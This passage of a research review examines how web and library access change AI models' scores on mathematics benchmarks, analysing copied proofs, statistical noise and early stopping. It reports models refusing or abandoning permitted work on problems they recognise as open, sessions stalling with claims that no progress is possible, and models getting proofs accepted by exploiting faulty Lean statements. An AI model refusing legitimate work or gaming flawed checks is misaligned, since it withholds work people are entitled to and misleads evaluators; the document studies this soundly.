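| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All seven (of 280 attempts) | 19 | 15 | 112 | 93 |

Across all 14 runs, the models made 560 attempts at solved problems in each condition. They succeeded in 28 closed-book attempts (5.0%), 25 with frozen retrieval (4.5%) and 181 with the live web (32.3%). The overall access gap is 153 successes, or 27.3 percentage points.

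Searching the older literature made no clear difference. By the scores in the paper, frozen retrieval beat closed-book in two runs, did worse in four and tied in eight. (The paper's text gives three rather than four, which is correct only after the researchers exclude certain problems for each model.) With so few successes, the drop from 28 to 25 could easily be due to chance.

The gain from the live web seems to have come mostly from access to the solutions rather than from background literature. The live web provides both, whereas frozen retrieval provided background literature without the solutions and produced almost none of the gain. Of the 181 live-web successes, 167 came from attempts that had opened a known source of the solution.

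The two search conditions differ in their sources as well as their dates. Frozen retrieval covers a few scholarly sources and question-and-answer sites, while the live web also includes code repositories and forums where a model might find legitimate help with Lean. Such help probably explains little of the gain, since only 14 live-web successes came from attempts in which the model had not opened a known solution.

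Search also seems to add little on other tasks that have no finished answer to find. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. It included a task only if adapting public work would still leave substantial engineering to do. The models could search a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, but this had no measurable average effect on their scores.

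### Erdős problem 152

The effect of a published solution is especially clear for problem 152, the conjecture about isolated sums in Sidon sets. A Sidon set with *n* members has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 different sums. Google DeepMind's system also proved a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the number of isolated sums grows at least in proportion to *n*². This means that at least some fixed share of the sums is isolated in every large Sidon set.

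In December 2025, Bloom's page for the problem suggested that the stronger version might be true, but listed no partial results or references. Models in the frozen condition could not open the page, but it probably would not have helped them much with a proof.

DeepMind's Lean proof went online on 3 April 2026. Of the 14 attempts with the live web, 11 succeeded, while none of the 28 without it did. If access to the proof made no difference, the chance of all 11 successes falling in the first group would be about one in 12 million.

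Yao and colleagues used training cutoffs from June to September 2026 for the seven models. The proof was public before all of these dates, so it may have been in some models' training data. If it was, those models still could not reproduce it closed-book, although most could use it once they had the text. For the four models with downloadable weights, the cutoffs are release dates, so their training may have ended before the proof appeared.

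The 28 failures do not prove that these models could not solve the problem. Each of Yao and colleagues' models had only four attempts without the live web, and many of the native ones ended within minutes. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their simplest agent 100 independent attempts at the same problem.

### Why removing the copied proofs does not measure reasoning

In 167 of the live-web successes, the model had opened a known solution. Excluding those leaves 14 successes in 560 attempts, or 2.5%, whereas the same models succeeded 28 times closed-book. If these counts measured reasoning ability, they would mean that web access had halved it.

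More likely, the models looked up some solutions they could have worked out themselves. Suppose a model can solve three of ten problems on its own and can find published solutions to eight, including those three. If it always searches first, it will submit eight copied proofs. Discarding them leaves it with a score of zero, although it would score three without web access. A model that could solve all ten would also score zero if it looked them all up.

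Retrieval replaces attempts in this way because the model stops working once it finds a finished proof. In the continuation version, GPT-6.1-sol's median closed-book attempt lasted the full 180 minutes, while its median live-web attempt lasted 101 minutes. Of its 50 live-web attempts, 29 ended with a submission, compared with eight closed-book attempts.

Opening a source also does not show that the model needed it. Cole and colleagues compared runs with and without search and found that 132 of 180 ideas models had retrieved from the web also appeared in the same model's offline runs. The share would surely be much lower for proofs of research conjectures, which are harder to reinvent than engineering ideas.

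The closed-book results suggest that about 28 of the 560 live-web attempts would have succeeded without the web. If so, at least 153 of the 181 live-web successes (85%) depended on it. The log review flags 167 (92%). The two methods roughly agree on how many successes depended on the web, but they differ widely on what the models can do alone, because the log review leaves only 14 successes unflagged, half the closed-book estimate of 28.

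Leaving the flagged attempts out of the total as well does not solve the problem. The success rate is then 3.6% (14 of 393 attempts), still below the closed-book rate. Yao and colleagues report how many successful attempts opened a known solution, but not how many unsuccessful ones did, so some of the remaining attempts may also have involved a published proof.

### What the access gap measures

Yao and colleagues interpret the access gap as an estimate of how retrievable the answers are. It more precisely estimates how much a particular model gains from the web as it is on a particular day, with a given harness and time limit. The gap is also a net figure, so if web access helps a model solve ten problems it would otherwise have missed but distracts it from two it would have solved, the gap is eight.

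The gap between a model's scores with and without the web doesn't measure reasoning, and it is hard to interpret without both scores. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both have a gap of 20 problems, but GPT-6.1-sol solved seven problems closed-book and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four. Qwen3.8-27B has by far the smallest gap because it almost never produced a valid proof, even when a solution was available. A very strong model could have an equally small gap, since a model that solves 38 of the 40 problems without the web can solve at most two more with it.

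The gap between results with and without the web also depends on how persistently the agent works. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap was six problems in the native version and 20 in the continuation version, although the model, the problems and the web were the same.

The choice of problems probably made the gap larger than it would be for a typical recent result. Yao and colleagues chose solved problems whose solutions they could verify by computer, and gave extra points in their ranking to problems with a complete Lean proof. As a result, 34 of the 40 have a public Lean proof that a model can adapt. With only a prose article, the model would have to translate the solution into Lean within three hours, and would probably fail more often.

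The gap between scores with and without the web can change over time, even on the same problems. If somebody posts a Lean proof of one of the problems next month, a model's live-web score may rise although the model has not improved. *Re²Math* (2026), a benchmark for finding theorems needed in research proofs, uses a fixed collection of sources for this reason. According to its appendix, changes in search results and differences in how search services rank and open pages have nothing to do with the mathematical skill under test, and unrestricted browsing would turn the task into "open-web source hunting".

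*TheoremGraph* (2026) gives an example of such source hunting. In one of its tests, a model reads a mathematical passage with a citation removed and has to identify the theorem the author cited. A model with unrestricted web search can search for an exact quotation from the passage, find the original paper and read the missing citation there. Its success is then weak evidence that it understood which theorem the argument needed. The test also did not equalize search budgets across conditions, so score differences partly reflect how long models kept searching.

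Yao and colleagues set the same three-hour limit in every condition, which makes their comparison fairer. However, searching uses up some of that time, which could slightly lower scores with frozen retrieval, where there is no solution to find.

A closed-book score can also include solutions the model learned in training, so the researchers calculated scores that leave out, for each model, problems that its developer's AI had solved or whose solutions appeared by the model's cutoff. Across the 14 runs, the models succeeded in 20 of 266 attempts closed-book and 88 of 266 with the live web. The gap is 25.6 percentage points, almost the same as before, so it does not depend on the problems whose solutions a model was most likely to have learned.

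### How much rests on a few problems

The closed-book and frozen scores come mostly from the three problems with short human solutions, including a conjecture about the ranks of matrices. The researchers gave all three an importance rating of 3, below their usual minimum of 4, but included them under an exception for problems with recent human solutions.

Without the live web, the models succeeded in 44 of 84 attempts (52%) on those three problems and nine of 1,036 (0.9%) on the other 37. The average of about 5% therefore describes neither group well. Without the exception, most models' closed-book scores would have been close to zero.

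GPT-6.1-sol had at least six of the nine successes on the harder problems. In the continuation version, it solved seven problems closed-book and five with frozen retrieval, so at least four of the seven and two of the five must have been outside the easy three. Most of the other models never solved more than three problems in either condition, and all of their successes could have been on the easy ones. Without the live web, models solved only one of the 21 problems with the top importance rating, and only once. That problem was Stallings' equalizer conjecture in group theory, which a single finite object can settle.

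With one attempt per problem, small differences between scores mean little. GPT-6.1-sol's seven successes out of 40 are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 32%. GLM-5.3 solved two problems closed-book in the native version and none in the continuation version, even though being able to keep working should not have made it worse. Luck could account for much of the difference between the models that scored two, three and four.

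The evidence for the access gap is much stronger. In the continuation version, six of the seven models solved at least 12 more problems with the live web than without it, far more than the differences between repeated closed-book runs. But all the runs used the same 40 problems. A new selection with more easy problems or fewer public Lean proofs could produce a much smaller gap.

### Published solutions that the models did not use

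Even with the live web, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, proved only 27 of the 40 solved problems. At least seven of the 13 it missed had a public Lean proof. Across all 14 runs, 379 of the 560 live-web attempts failed.

A model could fail because it never found the solution, or because it found it but could not turn it into an acceptable submission. Yao and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind. Adapting a published Lean proof can take work because the benchmark fixes one version of Lean and one of Mathlib, and a proof written for other versions may not compile. The published theorem may also be stated differently from the one in the task, and the model then has to prove that the published theorem implies the task's.

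Different models seem to have failed for different reasons, judging by how their attempts ended. GPT-6.1-sol left a Lean file in all 50 of its live-web attempts in the continuation version, but the checkers accepted only 28 of these files, including one for a problem in the open group. It ran out of time in 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never ran out of time, but the harness ended 27 of its attempts because the model had gone 20 rounds in a row, or 30 out of 40 rounds, without using its tools.

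The live-web score is therefore also an imperfect measure of search, because it depends on finding a solution, adapting it and continuing to work until the proof compiles. To test search alone, an evaluator could ask for the source of the solution and check whether it was correct, without requiring any Lean code.

### Three accepted proofs of open problems

The checkers also accepted three submissions for problems in the open group, one each from GPT-6.1-sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All three were produced with the live web in the continuation version. The open group consists of well-known questions, such as Lehmer's totient problem, which concerns how many whole numbers from 1 to *n* share no factor with *n* except 1. If *n* is prime, this count is *n* − 1. Lehmer asked whether the count can ever divide *n* − 1 evenly if *n* is composite.

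The three acceptances were counted before any review. Under their rules, the researchers review the problem statement whenever a proof of an open problem is accepted, because they consider a mistake in the Lean version more likely than new mathematics. Their paper does not name the three problems or give the outcome of the reviews. Its introduction says that no model solved an open problem that lacked a published solution, so the researchers do not claim any of the three as a discovery. This wording does not rule out that a model found a solution online to a problem they had listed as open.

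That possibility is realistic, because a problem can stop being open during an experiment. The researchers rechecked during the tests that all 50 problems were still open, but they could have missed a solution, or one could have appeared afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős conjectures as open in August 2026, and people and AI systems had solved a quarter of them by the end of October.

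The results also weakly suggest that the models found something online. They made 140 attempts at the open problems in each condition, and all three acceptances came with the live web. If access made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 27. The models may have found a genuine solution, or a published proof of a faulty Lean statement. A model may also have exploited a faulty statement without help, though one might then expect an acceptance in the other two conditions.

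Original proofs are the least likely explanation, at least for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which never solved more than three of the 40 problems that had already been solved when they lacked the live web. Counting the three submissions as solutions to open problems would require knowing which problems they addressed, whether the Lean statements were correct and which pages the models had opened.

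## Access when no solution has been published

When a problem is unsolved, a model with web access cannot copy the answer but can still look up theorems, methods and partial results. Yao and colleagues found that access to older literature through frozen retrieval made no clear difference to the models they tested, though most of the problems had since been solved. Two other benchmarks from 2026 compare models with and without access to outside sources on problems that were still unsolved.

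### OpenProblemBench

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 unresolved problems from research papers, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, and the newest comes from a paper first posted in 2025. A model has up to 12 hours per problem and submits its argument in prose.

Other language models judge the argument. They classify the problem as solved, partially solved or unsolved, and grade partial results as trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough. A nontrivial result might prove the claim for a meaningful family of cases or improve a known bound. A breakthrough removes a central obstacle but leaves part of the problem open. Li and colleagues count both nontrivial results and breakthroughs as substantive partial progress.

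One of the physics problems concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of connections. The task is to decide whether the error in Pauling's standard estimate vanishes as that number grows, however large the network is. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does only for networks below a certain size relative to the number of connections. GPT-6 Astra proved it for networks of any size, and all four judges accepted its proof.

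The researchers compared three runs of Qwen3.8-Max on the same 82 problems to measure the effect of web access. Two runs used the Claude Code harness, one with web access and one without. The third used the OpenCode harness without web access. The model GLM-5.3, working offline, judged all three runs.

| Harness | Web access | Solved | Breakthrough | Nontrivial | Solved or substantive partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
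| Claude Code | No | 5 | 4 | 55 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 5 | 7 | 61 | 73 |
| OpenCode | No | 7 | 6 | 62 | 75 |

In Claude Code, the model solved five problems with web access and five without, but only two problems were solved both times. Substantive partial results rose from 59 to 68 with web access. Li and colleagues conclude that web access supports more substantive progress without raising the solve rate.

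### Did the web cause the extra partial results?

The OpenCode run had no web access, yet it produced 68 substantive partial results, as many as the online run, and solved two more problems. Changing the harness therefore raised the number of partial results by nine, the same increase as adding the web. The web may help within Claude Code, or the offline Claude Code run may have been unlucky, in which case almost any second run would have looked better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one run per condition cannot separate these explanations.

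A significance test requires the number of problems that improved and the number that got worse. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two conditions on the same problems, ignores problems whose result stayed the same and treats each change as a coin toss. If nine problems improved and none got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If 14 improved and five got worse, the figure would be about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. The researchers report the changes in each direction for solved problems, but only totals for partial results.

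The count also depends heavily on the judge. Four models judged the same 82 OpenCode submissions from Qwen3.8-Max and found 45, 48, 58 and 68 substantive partial results, with the highest count from GLM-5.3. Using one judge for both runs removes most of this problem, because a judge that gives high counts will do so for both.

Web access could still affect the judging, however. GLM-5.3 could not go online to check a theorem that the model had found there and cited. The judges also credit results that go beyond the problem file, even if they do not go beyond the published literature. If the file omits a published bound and the model finds it online, the judge may count the bound as progress. Some of the nine extra results may therefore be partial answers that the model found online.

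However, the file reduces the difference between the two conditions. It includes the background, known progress and references, so even the offline model starts with a summary of the literature. The web might add more for a model that received only the question.

### How large an effect could the test have missed?

Five out of 82 is 6.1%, but a model with a true solve rate anywhere from about 3% to 13% could plausibly have solved five (95% confidence interval about 2.6% to 13.5%).

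The comparison between the runs is almost as imprecise. Qwen3.8-Max gained three problems with web access and lost three, so the best estimate of the web's effect is zero, but the 95% interval extends about six percentage points, or five problems, in each direction. The result is compatible with web access doubling the number of problems the model can solve or substantially reducing it.

Given three losses, the model would have had to gain 12 problems, and so solve 14 online, for McNemar's test to reach the 5% significance threshold. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true net gain is around 12 problems, or 15 percentage points. Detecting a gain of five points would take almost 400 problems if the rate of losses stayed the same.

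The three gains and three losses may not be due to web access. When Li and colleagues changed only the harness, one new problem was solved and three previously solved problems no longer were. In all four cases, the judge rated the unsuccessful version a breakthrough, so both versions were close to the threshold for being counted as solved.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much results vary between identical runs. Its test has 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers, and the company Surge AI put each question to three models 20 times each. GPT-5.5 answered 27 questions correctly every time, 25 never, and the other 48 sometimes. The distribution of its successes suggests that two identical runs would disagree on roughly 15 of the 100 questions. On OpenProblemBench, the judgment of whether a problem was solved differed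 between runs with and without web access for six of 82 problems. Those problems are much harder, so the rates are not directly comparable, but six differences are not evidence that web access had an effect.

Repeating each attempt reduces this kind of noise. In the engineering benchmark described earlier, Cole and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of 26 tasks. For the seven strongest models, taking the best attempt on each task instead of the average raised the score by 14 to 18 points, so a single attempt can be misleading. But repeated attempts do not replace a larger set of problems, because scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts. Even with eight attempts per task, the interval for the leading model ran from 46% to 63%.

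### OEIS Open

An effect is easier to see on a benchmark where models succeed more often. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database whose volunteer editors approve each entry. Tsoukalas and colleagues had selected the conjectures and used AI to write them in Lean. As with the Erdős conjectures, a model has to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

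One of these conjectures, made by Felix Fröhlich in 2019, is that 43 is the largest number that needs at most two different digits in every base from 3 upwards. It is 1121 in base 3, 223 in base 4, 133 in base 5 and 111 in base 6, and it has at most two digits in any larger base. But 44 doesn't qualify, because it is 230 in base 4. A model proved the conjecture for about $5. The proof checks the numbers from 44 to 288 by computer, then shows that every larger number has three different digits in some base close to its square root.

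With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. For the library experiment, Adamczewski used a random subset of 100 conjectures and raised the limit to $200. Each of the three models attempted them with three versions of the agent:

- The basic agent had a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget.
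- The literature agent also had the source text of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers from arXiv, dated up to 2022.
- The third agent had no library, but could delegate work to further agents, keep notes in a persistent memory and maintain a to-do list.

None of them had an internet connection. Adamczewski found that neither the library nor the more elaborate agent affected accuracy. The nine scores were 28%, 29%, 29%, 36%, 37%, 39%, 39%, 39% and 41%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 29% with the basic agent, so the three lowest scores are almost certainly Gemini's. If so, the library changed Gemini's score by at most one point and each of the other two models' scores by at most five.

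This is stronger evidence than comparing five successes with five, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But it doesn't rule out a modest effect. On 100 conjectures, a score of 39% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Comparing results on the same conjectures with and without the library reduces the uncertainty, but if the library changed the outcome on ten of them, the 95% interval for its effect on one model would still extend about six points either way.

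### Why the library may not have helped

There may have been little to read about these conjectures. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Tsoukalas and colleagues had also asked Gemini to leave out famous problems, so the selection favoured obscure ones. Even a paper that cites a sequence may not mention the conjecture about it. Still, the library could have helped with the conjectures whose entries do list something. Adamczewski breaks down success rates by number of citations, but pools the runs with and without the library, so the breakdown cannot show whether the library helped more on the better-studied sequences.

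The library's age is a second possible reason. Several of the conjectures date from 2023 or later, so no paper in the collection can discuss them. Older papers can still help, since a proof often needs an older technique rather than a paper about the conjecture itself. The library also lacks textbooks and the many journal articles that never appeared on arXiv. The agent's listed tools include no search engine, so the models presumably had to search the files for words from the command line. Such a search easily misses a theorem stated in different terms or mostly in formulas.

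The models may also have learned the useful results in training. All three models came out in 2026, and their training data very probably included much of the mathematics on arXiv in 2022. Claude Fable 5, which Adamczewski ran only with the basic agent, proved a 2023 conjecture about the coefficients of a family of power series at a cost of $110. Its proof uses a lemma of Dwork and a strengthened version of a congruence due to Kazandzidis, and the model could not look up either result. This explanation has not been tested directly. It is most plausible for standard results, since a model is less likely to have learned an obscure lemma that appeared in one paper.

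Reading also uses part of the budget. On these conjectures, the success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so a model that spent half its money on reading would lose about three points. Access to the library would have to add more than that to produce a visible gain.

Faulty Lean statements could also hide an effect of access. N. J. A. Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, conjectured that one sequence matches, after a shift, another sequence shown in a figure in a research paper. Resolving the real conjecture requires the paper, but the Lean version given to the model defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate and did not require the paper.

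OEIS contributors found further examples in a mailing-list discussion, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026). In one, a model disproved the claim that a sequence is defined for every positive whole number by pointing out that it is undefined at zero. Adamczewski advised scepticism about any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together settled 153 conjectures, at least 53 of them for about $3 or less. Many of those 53 are probably easy. But a model can exploit a faulty conjecture with or without a library, so faulty conjectures raise both scores and make a real difference between them harder to see.

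### Tools that compute and check

Other tools have had much larger effects than a library, though not always in the same direction. Stump and colleagues turned code execution off when they prepared their questions in spring 2026. In earlier trials, models with access to it had resorted to brute-force computation, run into timeouts and errors, and generally done worse than models without it.

By September, the effect had reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68 of the 100 questions correctly with web search but no code execution, and 90 with both. Without code execution, it often used up its token budget on repeated web searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. Even if it had got all 16 right, it would have reached only 84, so the exhausted budgets do not explain the whole gap. The run with code execution also used a higher effort setting, which may account for some of the gap.

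The answers to these questions were not public, so the searches could find related papers but not the answer key. Models working on an unsolved problem similarly have no published solution to find. A search tool can then hurt their results, because a model that keeps looking for one has less of its budget left to work on the problem.

*AutoformBench* (2026), a test of Lean proofs in advanced mathematics, shows that a model can depend much more on checking its work than on reading. With all their tools, the models solved 36 to 45 of 72 problems. Without the tools that run Lean, a Gemini model solved one and GPT-5.6 Sol solved four. In a separate experiment on 341 tasks, giving Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash the source textbook did not clearly improve their overall results.

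The right textbook made little difference to the models once they had the formal statement and its context, which suggests that an old or poorly chosen library is not the only reason reading may fail to help. However, these are established results, which models may well know from training. The live-web results of Yao and colleagues showed that written sources can help with Lean proofs when they contain the solution.

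### Restricting access to unsolved problems

These results favour keeping models off the live web when an evaluator counts only complete solutions. None of the comparisons showed an increase in solved problems with access to literature, although they could have missed a gain of several percentage points. The risk of allowing web access is easier to demonstrate, because at least 1% of the "open" Erdős problems in the Aletheia study already had a full or partial solution. If the same share applied to 82 problems, about one would have such a solution. If that solution was complete and a model found it, a model that had solved five problems itself would appear to have solved six.

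An evaluation can remove web access and keep other tools. A proof checker and a way to run code cannot reveal a solution if the sandbox is offline and its files don't contain one, and losing these tools hurts current models far more than losing a library of papers has been shown to. Adamczewski and Bloom still supply the same papers in their Erdős benchmark because future models may make better use of them. Another reason to keep the library is that mathematicians have studied most of the Erdős problems for decades, so the null result from little-known integer sequences may not apply.

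Partial progress needs a different setup. It is the only outcome that web access may have improved, but it is also where a model can copy the most on an unsolved problem, since papers and problem listings often describe partial results in detail. An evaluator who wants to reward new progress could give the model and the judge the same library with a cutoff date, and tell the judge to check whether each claimed advance is already in it. Running each condition several times would then show whether reading improves the model's own work, which the single runs on OpenProblemBench cannot show.

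## Stopping early, and being told that a problem is open

Web access might also lower a model's score. A model that reads online that a problem has been open for 60 years may stop without trying, though it would have tried without access. If so, an evaluator could raise the score by removing search.

But a missing attempt can have other causes. A model may recognise a famous problem from its training data, which described the problem as unsolved. It may also stop early on any task that looks too hard, with or without information that the problem is open. Removing search would not help in either case.

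### Sessions that ended within minutes

Yao and colleagues ran native sessions, which ended when the agent stopped, and continued sessions, in which the harness restarted agents that stopped early. Agents often stopped early in the native sessions, where Claude Sonnet 5.5's median closed-book attempt lasted about 18 seconds of the 180 minutes available. The table gives the median length of each model's native attempts on all 50 problems and the number of the 40 solved problems that it proved.

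| Model | Native minutes, closed-book | Native minutes, live web | Closed-book solves, native | Closed-book solves, continued | Live-web solves, native | Live-web solves, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 26.6 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 102.2 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
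| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 14.2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 180.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Continuation raised the combined closed-book score of the Claude and GPT models from 2 to 13 out of 120. If continuation made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The other four models, all open-weight, solved 7 out of 160 in native sessions and 6 in continued ones. Early stopping can therefore change which group scores higher. The open-weight models had the higher success rate in native sessions (4.4% against 1.7%) but the lower one in continued sessions (3.8% against 10.8%).

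The agent program does not explain why Claude stopped so soon, because the four models with downloadable weights also ran in Claude Code, and the median length of their native attempts ranged from 14 minutes to the full three hours. Minutes are only a rough measure of effort, since models produce text at different speeds. A long session also does not guarantee results, as Qwen3.8-27B usually worked until the limit and proved almost nothing.

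The message that restarted a session stated how much time was left and whether a submission had passed, and it suggested specific work to do with the tools. Some of the improvement may come from that advice rather than from the extra working time. Even so, 41 of Claude's 50 continued closed-book attempts stalled, with the model repeating that no progress was possible. Its median attempt in this condition lasted 5.1 minutes, so its four successes are weak evidence of what it could do in three hours of real work.

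### How much a listing can explain

Reading an online problem listing cannot be the only cause of early stopping, because the Claude and GPT models stopped just as early without web access. The problem files did not reveal whether a problem was open either, because the researchers had removed the lines that stated its status.

Claude's live-web results are also evidence against the listing being the main cause. Claude solved 6 problems in native sessions and 24 in continued ones, so in native sessions it missed at least 18 problems whose solutions it could find and use. Somebody had already solved these problems, and an up-to-date listing would have shown that. Claude seems to have stopped before searching properly.

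Frozen retrieval is a better test of whether reading that a problem is open makes a model stop early. All the material predates the solutions, so any page that mentions a problem's status should describe it as open. Yet the native attempts of the Claude and GPT models were slightly longer with frozen retrieval than closed-book: 0.4 minutes against 0.3 for Claude, 3.6 against 3.1 for GPT-6.1-sol, and 3.1 against 1.7 for GPT-6-luna. But searching takes time, which could hide a tendency to stop sooner after the search.

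The effect of frozen retrieval on how many attempts left a Lean file varied by model. GPT-6.1-sol left one in 25 of its 50 native closed-book attempts but in only 11 with frozen retrieval, as would be expected if old pages had led it to stop early. Claude's count rose from 3 to 18. Across all seven models, the total fell from 90 to 77 out of 350. The frozen condition excluded erdosproblems.com, where a model would be most likely to see a problem listed as "open", so it may understate the effect of such a listing.

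It is harder to rule out that a model stopped early because its training data described a problem as open. The 50 problems include famous ones, such as a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI posted a solution to this version in September 2026, but the training data of the Claude and GPT models ended in June. A model that recognised the problem from its training data would have classified it as open. If a web search could correct this, removing search would make the model more likely to stop early.

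Yao and colleagues do not report how often the models gave a problem's status as their reason for stopping. This makes it difficult to tell whether the models stopped because they recognized a problem or because they tend to stop on hard tasks in general, since the most famous problems are usually very hard too.

### Prompts that mention the status

A model can also learn from the prompt that a problem is open. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, describes such a case involving AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many simple rules and, after each round, gives more weight to the examples that the latest rule got wrong. Researchers asked in 2012 whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to work on this question because it recognised the question as open, and Wang had the same difficulty with every model he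 used.

The models may have recognized the problem from memory, but they could also have learned that it was unsolved from the last line of the problem statement, which was headed "Unsolved problem target". Wang did not run the same prompt without that line.

Follow-up messages telling the models to keep pushing for a complete solution also produced no real progress. The breakthrough came after Claude summarised the failed attempts and proposed two paths, a proof and a counterexample. When explicitly told to pursue the counterexample, GPT-5.4 Pro found a construction in which the weights never settle into a cycle. The original work took 133 prompts to that model and about 64 hours of its response time. A model that refuses a problem may thus be able to help solve it, though in this case it needed a new direction as well as more time.

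In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove or refute each of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. In this first pass, the model could search the web and made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. Some responses seemed to concentrate on reviewing the literature and discussing the conjecture's status instead of working on the mathematics. The researchers changed their prompts partly because of this behavior.

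The researchers removed web search for the second pass, in which GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the 118 conjectures still unresolved. They also changed the prompt, instructing the model not to infer that a conjecture was unsolvable "because it is labeled open" or stop for that reason. The median response grew from about 25,000 to 34,500 output tokens, and the model proposed 26 more proofs or counterexamples.

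Besides removing search, the second pass used a stronger model and gave it the earlier attempt to build on, so the better results may not be due to removing search. The prompts also differed. The first had asked for precise citations, which Jenne and colleagues suspect encouraged literature searches, and had described "unresolved" as an acceptable outcome, which the second did not. They did not intend a controlled comparison, and they relied on language models to check the proposed solutions.

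In the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol received the full paper that posed each conjecture and still proposed 82 proofs or counterexamples, so knowing that a statement is a conjecture does not always prevent an attempt.

Evidence from programming suggests that prompt wording can have more effect than extra reasoning on whether a model acts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests agents on requests to fix bugs that do not exist, where the right response is to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Declining to fix a non-existent bug is different from abandoning a proof, but a sentence in a mathematics prompt, such as one that permits an unresolved answer, could plausibly have a similar influence.

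A model can also abandon an approach without ending the session. *QED* (2026), a paper on a proof-writing system, reports that models often drop a plan at the first difficult step and switch to a different strategy. A three-hour session may then consist of many attempts that were each dropped early. It is not clear that hiding a problem's open status would prevent this.

### Erdős problem 1196

The best-known case of a model told not to search concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {6, 10, 15}, where no member divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*. Problem 1196 asks whether any excess of the score over 1 must shrink to zero as the set's smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related Erdős conjecture about these scores, had tried to solve the problem and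 got stuck.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he did not know its history and used a single prompt. The prompt, which readers discussed in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, began "don't search the internet" and described the task as a test of the model's ability to write new and creative proofs. The model produced a proof after 80 minutes.

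Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened the argument. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a paper they wrote with others on the problem, cites the company Math Inc.'s Lean version of the result.

One Hacker News reader thought the ban on searching was the key, because the model might otherwise have decided that the problem was impossible. Another pointed out that the model had learned from the internet anyway.

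The ban might have helped for a different reason, by keeping GPT-5.4 Pro from finding the usual approach and following it. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same sequence of moves, and that this was a slight wrong turn. GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had applied to this kind of question. This explanation is also a guess, since the model may already have known the usual approach from training.

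Testing whether the instruction mattered requires knowing how often the same model succeeds without it. Price's success does not show that, and it gives little information about the success rate with the instruction, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Price also regularly gave Erdős problems to AI models, and people hear about the attempts that work. Even if the prompt did help, the reason could be the ban on searching, the description of the task as a test, the request for originality or the absence of any statement that the problem was open.

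Some Hacker News readers tried the problem with AI models. One reported that GPT-5.5 Pro produced a proof after 17 minutes, while another used Price's prompt on the free plan and did not get close to a solution. They used different models, their answers were unchecked, and neither reported a matching run without the instruction. A solution was also public by then.

The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that removing search is not enough by itself. Problem 1196 was one of their 40 solved problems, and their seven models made 28 attempts at it without the live web, 14 of them with no search at all. The published totals imply that at least 23 of the 28 failed, even though the problem file did not say that the problem was open. Their task was harder than GPT-5.4 Pro's in one respect, because they had to write their proofs in Lean. Many of their native sessions also ended within minutes.

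### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published experiment appears to give models the same mathematics problems and change only whether the prompt calls them open, solved or of unknown status. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) reports a related test, in which a model received the same series of prompts for one solved problem and one open problem and produced a correct proof only for the solved one. But the two problems also differ in difficulty, so the result does not show what effect the label had.

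A suitable experiment would cross web access with stated status:

| | Status hidden | Status stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Web off** | The model gets only the problem | The prompt also says that the problem is open |
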